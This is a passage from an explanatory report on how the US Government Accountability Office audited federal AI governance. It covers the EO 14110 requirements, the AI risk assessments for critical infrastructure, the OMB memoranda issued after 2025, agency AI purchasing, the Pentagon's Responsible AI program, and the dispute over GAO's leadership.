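- Several technology recruitment programs had to start carrying out plans to bring in AI staff quickly.

GAO rated all 13 requirements "fully implemented" and made no recommendations. The rating meant that an agency had provided evidence that it had done what the order required, which was sometimes very little. For instance, the board only had to "consider" giving priority to AI projects, so it would have met the requirement even if it had rejected the idea. According to GSA officials, the board considered it verbally at two meetings in November 2023. The program then invited proposals in February 2024, and six agencies had applied by June. An agency could also receive the rating for late work, as GSA did for its framework, which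 was due in January 2024 and came out on 27 June.

The most important of the 13 was OMB's guidance, which included minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as assessing data quality and monitoring systems in use. GAO checked that the guidance covered the nine topics listed in the order. GAO did not examine whether agencies then applied the safeguards or whether the safeguards prevented any harm. The perfect score therefore shows that the White House and its agencies had written the required rules and set up the required bodies, but not that federal AI had become safer.

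GAO's selection of requirements also made a high score more likely, because it favored those with clear deliverables, such as a memorandum or a new council, over outcomes such as less discrimination or fewer errors. All 13 came from the parts of the order on managing AI, hiring staff and carrying out the order, so the result cannot be generalized to the other requirements, many of which were not yet due.

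A check like this still has some value, because it was too early to measure results and Congress needed to know whether agencies were missing deadlines. At the time of the earlier audit, OMB was more than two years past a statutory deadline for final guidance on AI, but it issued the guidance required by EO 14110 on the 150th day. Agencies seem to move faster when the current president wants something done. That also makes such progress fragile, and the order lasted only four months after GAO's report.

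### Risk assessments for critical infrastructure

EO 14110 also required agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and health care. Nine agencies, each responsible for one or more sectors, had 90 days to send their assessments to DHS. They submitted 17, one for each of the 16 official sectors and one for election infrastructure. GAO would probably have rated this "fully implemented" under the approach it used in September.

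In December 2024, however, GAO published an audit of what the assessments contained. Using federal guidance on risk, it identified six things that a sound assessment should do, consulted experts inside and outside GAO, and compared all 17 documents with the list. GAO's results were:

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
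| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The main gap was the likelihood of harmful events, which only one assessment covered. Most agencies described threats, weaknesses and possible damage, but the level of risk also depends on likelihood, so none of the agencies could evaluate it properly.

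A hypothetical water company faces two AI risks. An AI-written phishing email could cost it $1 million, and the failure of a model that controls chlorine doses could cost $20 million. Judged by damage alone, the model is the priority. But if the phishing attack has a 30% chance of succeeding in a given year and the model has a 1% chance of failing, the expected annual loss is $300,000 from phishing and $200,000 from the model. The company might still worry more about the model because people could be poisoned, but it needs to know both the likelihood and the damage to decide sensibly.

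The agencies had some good excuses. They had little time and little data on how companies in their sectors used AI or how often it failed. A precise probability might have been a guess, but a rough ranking would have been better than nothing, and DHS itself later suggested using percentages or rankings. Most agencies had also followed a DHS template that left out likelihood, the level of risk, and any link between each risk and the measures against it. GAO therefore addressed its only recommendation to DHS, asking it to quickly improve the guidance and template and share them with all nine agencies.

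DHS had already issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed with the recommendation and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. That was two months after the next assessments were due, so the agencies would not have had the guidance in time even if DHS had kept to its schedule.

DHS did not keep to its schedule, and GAO's web page for the report lists the recommendation as open. DHS told GAO that, because of a March 2025 executive order, officials had paused implementation of the government's wider infrastructure security policy while they reviewed it. As of February 2026, the department expected to finish the work by 31 March 2027, more than three years after agencies submitted the first assessments.

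## What changed after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed EO 14148, which rescinded EO 14110. GAO could no longer audit agencies against that order, but many of its duties soon returned in new documents. GAO kept auditing federal AI, with less help from the White House and, from the end of 2025, without a permanent head.

### The rules GAO audits against

On 23 January 2025 the President signed EO 14179, which called for an AI action plan and for changes to OMB's two 2024 memoranda on AI. OMB replaced both on 3 April. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

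Much of the old system survived. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer and compile an annual AI inventory, which EO 13960 and the 2022 statute require in any case.

Agencies must still apply extra safeguards to high-impact AI. As GAO explained in its July 2025 report on generative AI, an agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys such a system and then follow a minimum set of risk practices. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice based on a written assessment of that system, but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. These rules help auditors because each step should leave a document they can request.

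Agencies also had new duties to write a policy on generative AI and publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025. EO 14319, signed in July 2025, lets agencies buy only AI models that put truthfulness and ideological neutrality first. Neutrality will be hard to audit unless OMB or the agencies define a test for it. A 2020 statute still requires OMB to identify best practices for addressing AI's discriminatory effects, and OMB's next update is due by April 2027.

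In July 2024 GAO closed its roadmap recommendation to OMB as implemented, based on EO 14110. The order was rescinded six months later, but GAO still counted OMB among the agencies that had implemented a recommendation as of July 2025. This is defensible, since OMB had already published its main guidance on using AI when GAO closed the recommendation. But OMB has since replaced that guidance, so "implemented" describes the situation in 2024 and does not mean that OMB has a roadmap today.

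GAO rated 13 requirements of EO 14110 "fully implemented," but the order no longer applies. Some of its requirements have counterparts in later policy. For example, EO 14110 required OMB to convene a council of chief AI officers, and under M-25-21 OMB was to convene an interagency AI council by July 2025.

Findings based on EO 13960 were less affected, because that order is still in force. The Education Department had accepted GAO's recommendation to plan how to fix or retire AI that violates the order's principles, but only with a reference to EO 13960 "as amended by EO 14110". The department was writing guidance to satisfy both orders, but EO 14110 no longer applies.

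Agencies were already missing their deadlines for correcting their inventories before the president changed, so the change does not explain why they were so slow. The Commerce Department had told GAO it would finish by 30 September 2024, Agriculture by 1 December and Energy by 31 December. None had implemented GAO's recommendation by July 2025.

Four reports show what GAO did under the new rules. The two from 2025 only describe, while the two from 2026 also make recommendations.

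| Report | What GAO examined | Origin | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, generative AI | Use and management at 12 agencies | Request from two senators | None |
| September 2025, requirements | Laws, orders, guidance and oversight bodies | Comptroller General's authority | None |
| April 2026, purchasing | 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies | Request from two senators | Four to agencies |
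| October 2026, Pentagon | Responsible AI policy, with a survey of ten components | Senate committee report | Two to the Pentagon, plus a request to Congress |

The covert tests of commercial AI platforms that GAO ran in spring 2026 were about possible misuse, not about federal agencies' use of AI.

### Counting generative AI and the rules for it

In its July 2025 report, GAO compared the 2023 and 2024 AI inventories of 11 of the 12 agencies it reviewed. The other, the Defense Department, is exempt from the inventory requirement. The number of AI use cases rose from 571 to 1,110, and the number using generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Generative AI accounted for 250 of the 539 additional uses. Both inventories predate the change of president, so the 2025 rules did not cause the growth.

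The two years are not fully comparable. The 2024 instructions clarified what counted as research and development, which agencies leave out of their inventories. Officials at the Energy Department and NASA said their totals fell because of this. Total growth might have been higher if the definition had stayed the same. GAO also found duplicate entries and blank fields, the same kinds of errors it had reported in 2023, and judged the data good enough only for a general overview. VA did not check GAO's list of its generative AI uses in time, so GAO relied on its own reading of VA's entries.

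More than half of the 282 uses were not yet in operation. For 84 of them, the agency had only documented a need and what the system should do, and agencies were buying or developing another 75. The remaining 123 were in testing, in operation or retired. About 61% of the 282 were for internal support, such as improving staff's writing or summarizing reports.

GAO also asked all 12 agencies about their difficulties with generative AI. Officials at ten said existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, could hinder its use. Six had trouble keeping their own rules on its use up to date, and officials at five mentioned biased or false outputs. GAO reported these views without testing any of the systems. The Energy Department and OPM said they had used GAO's 2021 framework to guide their generative AI policies, which is some evidence that agencies find the framework useful for technology it was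 not written for.

In September 2025 GAO listed 94 AI requirements, in force as of that July, that applied government-wide or had government-wide effects. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. President Trump had signed all six orders, two in his first term and four in 2025. OMB was responsible for 15 of the requirements, including training staff and collecting the inventories. GAO did not check whether agencies were meeting any of the 94, but its auditors can use the list as a starting point for audit criteria.

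GAO also described ten bodies that oversee federal AI or advise on it. It relied largely on laws, charters and other documents, so some of the duties it lists may be out of date. For example, it lists a White House subcommittee set up in 2016 as responsible for making AI part of federal efforts to increase workforce diversity, though the Trump administration has worked to end diversity programs. GAO did not assess how active or effective the ten bodies were.

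### How agencies buy AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers individual systems in more detail. GAO studied 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, DHS, VA and GSA and analyzed 44 related contracts and agreements. It chose the sample for variety, so the results do not show how common any problem is across the government.

Several agencies had left important terms out of their contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, bought a tool that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. It had not obtained certain data rights, so it could not share the results with other federal and state agencies. For another tool, which uses generative AI to help write disaster plans, FEMA met its deadlines by using an existing contract, but that contract did not allow it to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

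The Pentagon first funded Maven, a program that analyzes imagery to identify potential targets, without well-defined requirements, because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables, and they are adding performance requirements to the next contracts.

Price was another difficulty. The Army considered AI targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicles, and one proposal would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, license fees alone would have exceeded $500 million a year. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper arrangement.

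GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. VA, for instance, bought a system called SoKat to look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It dropped the system in January 2023, before putting it into use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Officials did not document the lessons, even though VA has several other AI acquisitions related to suicide prevention. FEMA officials learned that their damage tool had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but they did not record that either. FEMA extended its use of the vendor for 12 months and had retired the tool by February 2026.

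M-25-22 says agencies should share such knowledge, including useful contract language, through an online repository run by GSA. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its staff to collect and submit lessons. All four agreed, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

The recommendations are modest given the problems GAO found, since recording a lesson does not recover data rights that an agency failed to buy. But officials at every agency told GAO they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and agencies can easily copy a tested contract clause.

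The audit cannot show whether M-25-22 has improved purchasing, because the agencies had signed all 44 contracts and agreements by February 2025, two months before OMB issued the memorandum. The agencies' policies as of September 2025 also showed that they were unprepared, but OMB had given them until 29 December to update those policies.

### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The Defense Department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI." A May 2021 memo from the deputy secretary set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. In October 2026 GAO reported on how well the department was carrying out this approach.

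GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI project. Officials for four of the projects said the requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials for three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and the other seven said someone would. All ten had taken at least one step to put the governance tenet into practice, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

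Six of the ten officials also said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. This could be a good sign, because careful teams usually find some. The four that found none may have had safer projects or may not have looked hard enough. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, although Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage.

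As GAO cautioned, the ten projects cannot represent the whole department. EconoTimes reported that in February 2026 officials knew of 378 AI use cases and thought the real number was probably higher. The answers also came from officials describing their own projects.

GAO's findings about the department's central staff do not depend on that small sample. The working council for Responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials at four of the ten components said that collaboration could have helped them with problems they had during the gap. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the department was restructuring it. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort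 were unfinished.

GAO recommended that the department's chief digital and AI officer define the council's role, set its meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. The department agreed. NPR reported that it had not made the changes by 22 October, but GAO had published the report only eight days earlier.

The department's priorities had changed since the survey. In August 2025 it had the chief digital and AI officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI first" military. According to GAO, the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment",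 NPR reported.

This makes the 2021 tenets a weaker standard for an audit. Czyz noted that they come from a memo rather than a formal department instruction. An official who ignores them may be following the secretary's newer priorities. A charter and more staff would help the people who still work on Responsible AI, but they would not settle how much weight the department gives to caution.

GAO therefore also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. This is a stronger step than another recommendation because Congress can require action by law. The department has followed some of GAO's past advice. For example, GAO found that the department had met a recommendation from a 2022 report by creating a process to review its AI strategy every year.

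### Cooperation from the White House

OMB and OSTP both gave interviews or written answers for the July 2025 report on generative AI. The audit began in June 2024, so they may have given some of these responses under President Biden.

Officials at OSTP and OMB declined to meet GAO for the September 2025 report. OSTP gave written feedback on the findings and technical comments on the draft. OMB did not respond to GAO's request for comments, and it had not commented on the July draft either.

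The refusal probably did little immediate damage, because GAO could list the requirements from public documents. GAO did not report that either office had withheld records. But OSTP was one of the ten bodies GAO described and directly or indirectly oversaw six of the others, so its officials were well placed to explain which of them were active. Such a refusal would do more harm to an audit of how well the White House manages federal AI.

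The agencies GAO audited were more cooperative. Officials at all four agencies in the purchasing audit gave interviews, including about their own mistakes, and the agencies accepted every recommendation. The Pentagon also accepted both recommendations GAO made to it.

### GAO's budget and leadership

In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half for fiscal year 2026. In November 2025 Congress instead kept GAO's funding at about $812 million.

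Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, to head the agency (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

Critics object to both the choice of Eric Ueland as Comptroller General and the way the President made it. Goldsmith (2026), in *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*, accepts that Ueland is "nominally qualified", having spent at least 15 years as a Senate staffer. But he questions whether a senior official from OMB, which he says has tried to undermine Congress's power over spending, can credibly lead the agency that helps Congress defend that power. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, reports that a Senate committee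 aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process through which Congress helps choose GAO's head.

Ueland's promise to uphold GAO's independence persuaded Senator John Curtis, one of his Republican critics, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

The disputes over GAO's budget and leadership are mainly about federal spending and Congress's role, and there is no sign that its AI audits played any part in them. The outcome could still affect AI oversight, because GAO audits OMB's compliance with AI law. A Comptroller General who was reluctant to examine the White House's management of AI could start fewer of the reviews that GAO does without a request from Congress, such as the one that produced the September 2025 list of requirements.

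By 1 December 2026 a Senate committee had advanced Ueland’s nomination. But Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, reported that Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, had blocked it from being included in a single vote on a group of nominees. Senate Republican leaders then left Ueland out of the group they hoped to confirm before the end of the session, according to Anderson (2026), in *GAO Watchdog*. The Senate could still vote on him separately. Tillis was one of the two senators who requested the AI purchasing audit, but he said he objected because the President had abandoned the traditional bipartisan selection process.
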